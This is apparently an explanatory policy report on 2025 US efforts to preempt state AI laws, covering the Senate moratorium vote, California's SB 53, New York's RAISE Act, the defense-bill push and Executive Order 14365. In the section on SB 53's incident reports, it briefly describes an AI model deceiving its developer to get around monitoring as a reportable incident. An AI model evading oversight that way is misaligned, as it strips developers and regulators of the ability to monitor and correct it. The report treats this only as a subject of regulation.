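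Supporters argued mainly for uniformity. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Moreno said, adding that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Supporters also said that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and almost 1,000 proposals pending.

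Those counts include deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots, among other subjects. No state had yet enacted a frontier-model safety law, so developers of those models did not yet face a patchwork of such laws, though bills pending in several states made it reasonable to predict one. But concern about inconsistent rules is a better reason for a single national standard than for a moratorium. Lutnick was wrong to claim that the bill created such a standard.

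Many opponents based their objections on that gap. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Blackburn defended Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. She said states had passed protections for children and performers while Congress had failed to.

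Republican opponents also argued for states' rights. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, organized a letter from 17 Republican governors. Some Republican senators thought their own states had good AI laws, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Forty state attorneys general also opposed the measure. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress did too, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

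Frontier models played little part in this opposition. Cantwell's side collected objections from more than a dozen groups in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The statements concern children online, performers, robocalls, self-driving cars and dockworkers' jobs, and none mentions catastrophic risk. A state legislator drafting a frontier-model bill had reason to welcome these allies, but could not assume they would keep opposing a moratorium if Congress exempted the subjects they cared about.

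### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise and the vote

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a version that cut the pause from ten years to five and named several subjects that states could still regulate. A law could now qualify for the exception either by promoting AI or by imposing no requirements outside federal and generally applicable law; the House version had required both. The text gave examples of generally applicable laws: those on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as common law, the rules that judges develop through cases.

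These laws also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it, so far as was reasonable to carry out their broader purposes. The same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that this phrase probably defeated the exemptions. A comma separated it from the list, which suggested that it applied to every item and not only the last. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition. They thought the compromise would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to protect, and that even if courts disagreed, companies would have grounds to sue.

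Supporters read the text more generously. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the list as extra reassurance, because generally applicable law already included civil rights statutes, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits. That description is fair for older laws that happen to cover AI, but it fits poorly with the laws states wrote because of AI, which were the ones in dispute.

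More than 130 organizations objected that many child-safety laws "burden AI systems by design". They also said states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome, although the text did not specify who had to prove what. By Monday evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal, and Axios (2025) reported that the criticism had centered on the burden test. In a statement reproduced by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy before preempting state laws.

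Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that the deal would have passed easily and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. His account is compatible with Blackburn's, since outside groups had explained the day before why the text would not do what she wanted.

Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the section. Their cosponsors included Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski and Democrats Ed Markey and Amy Klobuchar. Cruz withdrew the compromise, and shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1, which Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists as vote number 363. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that the amendment also removed the new $500 million. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed H.R. 1 as a whole, voted no.

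The 99–1 margin overstates how much senators disliked the idea of a moratorium. Cruz voted to delete the section from the bill, and once the deal had failed, his allies had nothing to gain by defending it. Steyer remarked that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". The vote is weak evidence of how many senators would have accepted another version.

### Would softer wording have saved a state law?

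Suppose Congress had enacted the House text in July 2025 and the RAISE Act had taken effect in the form New York's legislature passed. The developer from the earlier example releases a frontier model even though it failed the developer's own bioweapons test. New York's attorney general asks a court to stop the release under the RAISE Act's deployment prohibition.

The developer would answer that federal law bars the state from enforcing that rule, and would almost certainly win. A rule against releasing a model plainly restricts an AI model. The rule does not qualify for the first exception, because its purpose is to prevent disasters rather than to speed up adoption, and it imposes a requirement on AI that comparable non-AI products do not face. The second exception does not apply either, because the attorney general would be seeking civil penalties and an injunction.

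If New York had passed only a publication duty, and the developer released the model without posting the required report, the state would still lose. The moratorium covered laws "otherwise regulating" AI as well as laws restricting it, and it listed documentation among the forbidden requirements. The state might argue that public reports build trust and so help adoption, but even if a judge accepted that, the law would fail the second condition.

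Under the House text, a state could have saved either law by making it harsher, through criminal penalties. The second exception would have covered New York's prohibition on unsafe releases if the state had made violating it a crime, and would likewise have covered a publication requirement backed by a criminal penalty. Prosecutors could then have enforced the rule, though the words "to the extent that" leave some doubt about whether the state could also have brought civil cases.

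The compromise removed that route, but New York could have declined the new money and enforced whatever laws it liked. If it had accepted the money, it could not have enforced either law for five years. Neither law is generally applicable, since each covers only the developers of large AI models, and none of the listed examples concerns catastrophic risk. News From The States likewise reported that the compromise still barred laws that aim to regulate AI models.

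| State law | House text | Compromise, if the state takes the new money | Compromise, if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prohibition with civil penalties | Unenforceable for 10 years | Unenforceable for 5 years | Enforceable |
| Publication duty with civil penalties | Unenforceable for 10 years | Unenforceable for 5 years | Enforceable |
| Either rule with a criminal penalty | Enforceable, at least by prosecution | Unenforceable for 5 years | Enforceable |
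| Protection from lawsuits for developers that choose to publish | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The last row describes a hypothetical law that would have survived everywhere because it removes a legal obstacle for developers and requires nothing of them. So a state could have kept a softened law only by making compliance optional. Replacing a prohibition with a duty to publish would not have been enough.

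Under the compromise, a milder rule might have done better only if a state had written it to cover dangerous products of every kind, whether or not they used AI. Such a rule would have counted as generally applicable, and a court would have had to decide whether it unduly burdened AI. A duty to publish test results would probably have met that standard more easily than a ban on sales. But the frontier-model bills applied only to AI models above a computing threshold, and a drafter who kept that design would have gained nothing by dropping the prohibition.

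A gap in the House text might also have helped New York a little. The moratorium protected only AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", while the RAISE Act also covered a developer's own use of its models. The state could have argued that a model the developer never offered to anyone had not entered interstate commerce. This argument was unlikely to succeed, because courts usually read that phrase broadly. It would have applied equally to a prohibition and to a duty to publish before internal use.

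The hope of averting federal intervention seems a weak political motive for a state legislator to have dropped a prohibition in mid-2025, because supporters of the moratorium complained mostly about the number of different rules. If all fifty states imposed different publication duties, companies would still face the fifty sets of regulation that Altman objected to. A state could answer that complaint better by copying another state's law than by softening its own. The moratorium might also have persuaded some legislators that any frontier-model bill was a waste of time. That would have led to fewer bills, but it would not explain why the remaining ones lost their prohibitions.

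### What state legislators did in the meantime

State legislators mostly defended their right to regulate AI at all. On May 13, as the House committee began its work, the National Conference of State Legislatures wrote to oppose the ban. It worried, among other things, that states would lose control over where companies build data centers and who pays for the electricity. The conference also rejected the Cruz–Blackburn version. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the opponents included state legislators from all 50 states.

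States also kept legislating. Tene (2025) estimates in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures when the Senate voted. In New York, the RAISE Act was last amended four days after Cruz published his first text, and the amendments left its prohibition unchanged. Both houses passed the act on June 12. On Alvarez's reading, the Senate text then pending would have made the entire act unenforceable, regardless of the act's wording.

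Trump signed H.R. 1 on July 4 without the moratorium, five months before the New York Senate sent the RAISE Act to Governor Hochul. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose House committee had first approved the moratorium, said "We're still gonna work it" and that he hoped to have "state preemption in the end".

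## California's disclosure law, SB 53, July to September 2025

When the U.S. Senate struck the moratorium on July 1, 2025, Scott Wiener's SB 53 had already passed the California Senate, 37 to 0, on May 28, according to the Senate Rules Committee (2025). At that point, the bill would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and begun planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but it set no conditions on releasing a model. On July 8, Wiener expanded it into a safety bill for frontier models. Newsom signed the final version on September 29, making California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

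### What the working group contributed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had appointed a working group to study how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. They published their final report on June 17, 2025, three weeks before Wiener's rewrite.

The working group endorsed no particular bill in its report, but the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, matched most of the bill's new duties to passages in the report. The working group wanted developers to disclose their risks, safeguards and pre-release test results, and it wanted mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also noticed a gap in whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts, because a company that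 released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not be breaking any law.

The group's main historical example was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. That history supports a duty to disclose, but it is less useful for deciding whether the state should stop a company that discloses a danger and sells the product anyway. None of the passages that legislators quoted from the report recommends barring a release.

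Wiener did not follow all of the report's advice. The report cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, but he later agreed to a revenue threshold. It also called outside assessment of risks "essential", but the final law does not require it.

### Stricter in July, milder in September

On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) agreed with Wiener on amendments that made the bill considerably stricter, including a yearly outside audit starting in 2030. The committee's staff cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent for audits, but they linked to an earlier version of that bill. New York's legislators had deleted the audit requirement five weeks before.

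Amendments of September 5 reversed much of this.

| Provision | July 8 text | Amendments agreed July 16 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons for releasing a model | Only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk | For every covered release | None |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by the developer | No report | Report to the attorney general | No report |
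| Developer's own safety document | Write, implement and publish it | Same, plus a ban on false statements about compliance | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Publish | Publish | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a serious danger | $1 million per violation |
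| Equivalent federal incident rules | No provision | No provision | Developers may follow them instead, if the state approves |

The duty to give reasons was the closest SB 53 came to a special rule for dangerous releases. Under the July 8 text, a developer could have released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but it would have had to publish its reasons, how it reached the decision and what its tests could not show. Few executives would want to sign such a document, and after a disaster the victims' lawyers would have searched it for evidence.

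The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in a second analysis on September 11 that the cuts were made "to address opposition concerns". The record supports this, since the September text changed four provisions that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected to in July: the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered, whistleblower protection for contractors, the requirement that safety documents go into "specific detail", and a definition of dangerous capabilities that included assisting in a cyberattack. The groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

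Anthropic supported SB 53. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents include neither OpenAI nor Meta. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state Senate accepted the Assembly's version on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, so the bill had lost its unanimous support even in its milder form.

### What the law requires

The enacted text of SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reprints the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

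A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its own models internally. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The act sets no minimum standard for any of this, but the developer must comply with what it publishes. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that in July the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called this the basis of the bill, saying that companies choose their own protocols but publishing them makes them binding.

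Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

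Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The July text counted the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as an incident by itself, but the final law counts it only if someone is hurt or killed. One kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

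The provision on federal rules applies only to these incident reports, not to the framework or the transparency report. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard, and does so, satisfies the state's incident rules even if it reports nothing to California. If it falls short of that standard, it violates state law. A developer could therefore make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable against itself by declaring that it will follow it.

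SB 53 also repeats SB 1047's clauses that yield to federal preemption and to conflicting federal contracts. It preempts local law too, barring cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Releasing a model that failed its test

In the earlier example, a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has a model that fails the developer's own bioweapons test. If the failure reveals a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and the developer releases the model anyway, what happens next depends mostly on what the developer promised in its framework.

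If a developer promised only to consider test results, and did so, it can legally release a model that failed a test. It must publish a summary of the assessment and its result by the day of release. It does not have to notify the state separately, because a failed test is not a critical safety incident.

If the developer promised to withhold any model that failed, the release violates its duty to comply with its framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, about four and a half hours of this developer's revenue. SB 53 does not authorize the attorney general to seek a court order stopping the release, which SB 1047 would have allowed and other California law might allow.

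The developer could also drop the promise before releasing the model. It would then have 30 days to publish the changed framework and a justification. If it made the change on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and published both documents three weeks later, the attorney general could argue that the old promise bound the developer until the new version was public, but the law's text does not settle the point.

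A developer that hides the result risks a penalty for an incomplete report, and a second penalty if it makes a materially false statement about the risk. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

A developer with $400 million in revenue would not have to mention the test in its transparency report. It would also be exempt from the act's penalty clause, which covers only large developers.

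An employee who works on these risks could report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, with legal protection against retaliation. But the attorney general would have nothing to enforce under the act unless the developer had also broken one of its rules.

If someone later uses the model in an attack, the developer must report the incident. SB 53 does not change liability law, so victims could sue under whatever law already exists. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener promoted this limit when he announced the July amendments, ending one post with the words "No liability".

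### Why the law has no deployment prohibition

The order of events is evidence against the federal threat as the reason SB 53 lacked a prohibition. The bill had none when two state Senate committees approved it in March and April 2025, before the House took up the moratorium. Wiener did not add one in July either, when the moratorium had just lost 99 to 1 and the threat from Congress was at its lowest in two months.

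Wiener may have waited to expand the bill until he could see whether Congress's moratorium would make the work pointless. But the working group's report also came out in June, and Wiener's office said it had heavily influenced the amendments, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. Fear of preemption would have been a poor reason to choose disclosure over prohibition, since the House moratorium would have blocked both.

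There is much better evidence that the veto of SB 1047 influenced SB 53 than that the moratorium did. Wiener's statement in the committee analyses begins with the veto and describes SB 53 as drawing on the report that Newsom commissioned afterwards. He said he wanted the bill to be "the most scientific and fair law it can be", which seems to answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Supporters and opponents argued over how well the bill matched the report. Anthropic praised it for using disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The committee's September analysis discusses the veto at length and does not mention the moratorium.

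Still, the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain very well why he signed SB 53. He had objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added one for revenue, and the trade groups pointed out that this repeated the fault he had found in SB 1047. But SB 53 demanded less of developers, since it dropped the prohibition, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the state board. Newsom probably cared more about those burdens than his veto message suggested. Because they were all dropped together, nobody can tell whether he would have accepted a prohibition on its own.

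Lobbying had a separate effect, most visible in September. The earlier veto cannot explain the loss of the audit requirement, because the governor's own experts favored outside assessment. Companies and trade groups had more influence over the September cuts, though losing a previous bill to the veto gave the sponsor good reason to listen to them.

The federal government did influence the law in another way. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom justified the law partly by the absence of national AI safety standards and wrote that California was "pressing the federal government to act". He praised the provision on federal incident reports, which drafters had added after July, and asked the legislature to align state law with any federal standards that matched or exceeded SB 53. The provision and the request prepare for a federal law that California would welcome. They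 could also have made the state look more reasonable to a Congress considering preemption, but neither Newsom nor Wiener gave that as a reason.

### A national minimum or a national maximum

Newsom called SB 53 a "blueprint" for policy beyond California. Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) calls the law "a model for the nation to follow". By November, some people were proposing it as the federal standard.

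Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 already contains much of the case for a national version. The company preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that SB 53 formalizes what leading developers already do, so they could comply at little cost, and that the law would keep competition from pushing them to cut back their safety programs. A national version would extend those benefits to every state and spare companies from tracking several sets of rules. It would also avoid putting technical requirements that might soon be out of date into a federal statute.

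Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the opposing case. The group welcomed SB 53 as a first step for a state, but found four things missing from it as a national law:

- **Verification.** Without audits, the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion to learn that a company has broken its promises.
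- **Standards.** A developer could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and could discard a commitment by publishing an update.
- **Updating.** California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix its mistakes, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree.
- **Emergency powers.** No official could act quickly on evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

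The example of the do-nothing framework is slightly overstated. The act defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, so a court might reject a page that disclaimed any effort to do so. A thin framework would probably be accepted, though. Companies also have some reason to write one, since they must comply with their own framework and a vague promise is hard to break. The trade groups had complained in July that a developer might become "beholden" to the techniques in its published protocol.

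The point about updating is the most important of the four because it applies even if SB 53 is a good law for California. A state can start with disclosure and add requirements as it learns more, while Congress might not return to the subject for a decade.

How much that matters depends on whether states could go further than a federal version of SB 53. If they could, people in every state would get at least some disclosure, and states could add the missing audits or prohibitions. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would have overridden the prohibition in New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision and which Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the better model. In his signing message, Newsom said he wanted the federal government to match or exceed California's protections and to spare businesses "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He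 did not say whether other states should be free to demand more than the national standard.

States could also create something like a national standard by copying one another. MultiState (2025) suggested in October that if Hochul signed the RAISE Act, similar rules in two large states could make both laws harder to preempt. This is legally doubtful, because Congress can override two similar statutes as easily as one. It makes more sense politically, since matching laws weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. But the version of the RAISE Act before Hochul still contained a deployment prohibition, and SB 53 did not, so the two laws would match only if one state changed its text.

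## The defense bill and the executive order, November and December 2025

New York's RAISE Act still contained its deployment prohibition and was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in November 2025, when Republican leaders in Congress tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. After that attempt failed, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal officials to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold money from states whose laws were "onerous". The ten-year moratorium would have blocked mild and strict laws alike, but the order required officials to judge how burdensome each law was, so a state might now benefit from milder wording.

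### A second attempt in Congress

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, as StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd rule does not apply to it, but it normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than Republicans had. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the plan "a poison pill" and wrote "we will block it."

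David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the campaign with Scalise. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cites people familiar with the talks as saying the aim was to stave off regulation in New York and California. Trump publicly joined the campaign on November 18, telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

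Nobody outside the talks could check what the provision would have blocked. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA* notes that neither chamber had included preemption in the defense bill it passed, and that Scalise had released no text or summary. Some proposals in Congress would have replaced the state rules with narrow federal standards. A person familiar with the negotiations told TechCrunch that the talks had focused on narrowing the provision, possibly leaving states their authority over children's safety and transparency (reprinted in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*).

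If the provision had exempted transparency requirements, it could have left most of SB 53 in force while overriding the RAISE Act's prohibition. That would have given states a reason to replace prohibitions with publication duties, which no version of the moratorium did. But the evidence for the exemption is one unnamed person's account of an unpublished text, so a drafter in Albany could hardly have relied on it.

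Much the same people opposed the plan as in the summer. Among Republicans, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called it "a subsidy to Big Tech" and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "a terrible provision". On November 25, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a federal moratorium (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Members of the defense committees in both chambers also resisted the addition to the defense bill.

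On December 2, Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that leaders were looking at other places. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was franker the same day, saying that the White House was trying to find something that "preserves states' rights" and that "Both sides are kind of dug in." Republicans were divided and needed Democratic votes, which explains the retreat better than preemption's poor fit with a defense bill. Government Technology linked the scarce support to the lack of a national AI standard, which had also hurt the moratorium.

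Congressional leaders released the final defense bill on December 7 without a preemption provision. Trump announced the next day that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week.

### The draft that leaked in November

The White House had prepared the order before the defense bill failed. On November 19 the news site Transformer published a six-page draft titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to delay the order while they sought preemption through Congress. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) describes a summary of the draft, which gave Sacks a role in most of the work it assigned to agencies.

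*Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription posted on the forum LessWrong, preserves the text. In the order's purpose section, the drafters attacked SB 53 as "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law". They called the idea of catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion", and blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stoke fear of AI to win rules that favor particular companies. They also complained of "subjective safety standards", which fits the RAISE Act's "unreasonable risk" test much better than SB 53, since SB 53 sets no safety standard.

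Trump signed a version without any of these passages on December 11. Bullock thought their deletion lowered the chance that officials would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He expected them to treat New York's RAISE Act the same way.

Less conspicuous edits changed which laws the order covered. In the draft, the word "onerous" appeared only in a heading, and a state could lose broadband money over any AI law the Commerce Department identified. The signed order requires the department to identify "onerous" laws, and only those laws cost a state its money. The draft also told the Justice Department to challenge "State AI laws", while the signed order limits this to laws inconsistent with the order's own policy. The signed order also lets the Commerce Department list state laws that promote innovation, which the draft did not.

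The White House had hinted as early as July that it would judge state AI laws by how burdensome they were, when its AI Action Plan proposed revoking broadband money from states with overly burdensome ones. California's legislators made their cuts to SB 53 in September, after the plan came out, but the record links those cuts to trade groups' objections.

### What the order told officials to do

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the official text of Executive Order 14365. The order's one-sentence policy commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Most of the order's other provisions apply to state laws that conflict with this policy. The order does not define "minimally burdensome" or "onerous".

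**The AI Litigation Task Force.** The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and allowed any other ground the attorney general found. Bullock expected "slim pickings" because a company that could show that federal regulations preempted a costly state law could already have sued on its own, and he knew of no such suit against the most notable state AI laws.

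The order required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws by March 11, 2026, identifying onerous laws and laws to refer to the task force. The evaluation had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order does not specify whether a law of either kind automatically counts as onerous, which determines whether a state loses broadband money over it.

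By the same date, the department had to announce that states with onerous AI laws could not receive BEAD's non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows. Cruz's final text had let states avoid the risk by declining new money. Bullock points out that the order removed that option by putting existing allocations at risk.

The order also directed every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that state and local governments receive from the federal government. A state that had already enacted an offending law could still qualify for these grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law for as long as the grant ran. The BEAD condition does not include this option.

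A ruling in early November 2025 gave states some hope of defeating these conditions in court. A federal judge in Rhode Island held that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants. The judge found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on conditional spending. States would find it harder to challenge decisions about BEAD as arbitrary, because Congress exempted those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that forbids arbitrary agency action.

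The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days from the list's publication to open a proceeding on a disclosure standard that would preempt state law. The order cites no statute for this proceeding. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, suggested that the same wording in the draft, read charitably, might mean that the commission and Sacks would only suggest a standard for Congress to enact.

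The order gave the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, until March 11 to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs. The target was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, may force models to "produce false results". Bullock found this preemption theory unprecedented and weak. Colorado prohibited only differential treatment that was already unlawful, and a false output does not necessarily deceive customers if the company tells them enough about how it arises.

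Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They had no deadline.

### The exempted subjects

The order lists exemptions only in its section on the federal bill. Sacks and Kratsios may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (except general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The fourth exemption is for "other topics as shall be determined". The November draft had no exemptions.

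None of these exemptions limits the task force, the Commerce Department's list, the grant conditions or the two commissions, so the Justice Department could sue a state over a child-safety law without violating the order. Sacks said at the signing that officials would not do so. "We're not going to push back on all of them," he said of state laws, giving children's safety as an example (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). He may have meant this, but it was only a promise about how officials would use their discretion. A commentary posted by the National Education Policy Center accused him of misleading Republican governors about how far the exemption reached.

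The exempted subjects do not include catastrophic risk, so even the proposed federal bill would not have protected frontier-model laws unless Sacks and Kratsios used the open-ended fourth entry to exempt them. Bullock noticed that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House disliked as child-safety laws, or amend them to focus on children. For drafters worried about federal action, adding protections for children may have been safer than weakening the rest of a bill.

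### The administration's case and the objections

The administration defended the order mainly as a way to make AI rules consistent across states. The White House complained in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". Sacks said more than 100 had already passed, a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois. Officials also warned that American companies would face restrictions their foreign competitors did not, and that the strictest states would end up setting national policy.

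The warning about the strictest states is partly right for frontier models. A developer usually sells the same model nationwide, so a prohibition in one large state could change or delay what everyone else gets. A duty to publish a report has much less effect on other states, where people can just read the report. The complaint about a patchwork was weaker, because California was the only state with a frontier safety law when Trump signed the order. The order also stresses the burden on start-ups, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large companies.

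Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act required a developer to obtain any state's approval, so Trump's own explanation fits these laws even less well. He said at the signing that developers needed "a central source of approval" and could not seek 50 approvals from 50 states.

Critics mainly argued that the president lacked the power to do what the order seemed to promise. John Davisson, litigation director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the order did not "identify any legal authority that would allow the Executive to preempt state laws", according to EPIC's *The Record* (2025). He was right about the FCC, but the order does name a statute for the FTC's theory. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that people had long tried to fit expansive theories into that statute and "they typically fail", according to Axios' *Why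 Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC's director, Butler (2025), added that there was little evidence of agreement even in Congress on what federal rules should replace the state ones.

Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) notes that state attorneys general also objected, urging the FCC not to preempt AI laws. DeSantis, who was pursuing his own AI legislation, said four days after the signing that he was not concerned because the order "doesn't apply against the states directly". He also said he was confident Florida would win any lawsuit. If other governors shared his view, the order would have put little pressure on their legislatures.

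### What a drafter had to gain from milder wording

Several passages in the order suggest that officials would spare a mild law. The order promises action against "the most onerous and excessive laws", lets the Commerce Department praise some state laws, and withholds broadband money only from states with onerous ones. On this reading, a state could reduce its risk by replacing a ban on deployment with a publication requirement, because a rule that can keep a model off the market is plainly more burdensome.

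But disclosure is also the only kind of requirement that the order both marks for the Commerce Department's list and proposes to replace with a federal standard, and disclosures make up most of SB 53. The administration's complaint about "disclosures, and reporting requirements" and the November draft also suggest that it objects to laws like SB 53. A New York legislator who read the draft would have learned that White House staff objected to SB 53, the mildest frontier safety law any state had considered enacting in full, and that New York might face the same treatment if it copied California.

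The table compares how exposed each kind of state law was under the order.

| Part of the order | Deployment prohibition | Publication duty |
|---|---|---|
| "Onerous" laws, with loss of BEAD money | More exposed, because it can stop a release | Less exposed, because leading developers already publish similar documents |
| Laws that alter truthful outputs (Commerce list and FTC statement) | Possibly exposed through the safeguards it leads developers to add | Not exposed |
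| Unconstitutional compelled disclosure | Not exposed | Exposed if the duty violates the First Amendment |
| Commerce Clause lawsuits | More exposed | Less exposed |
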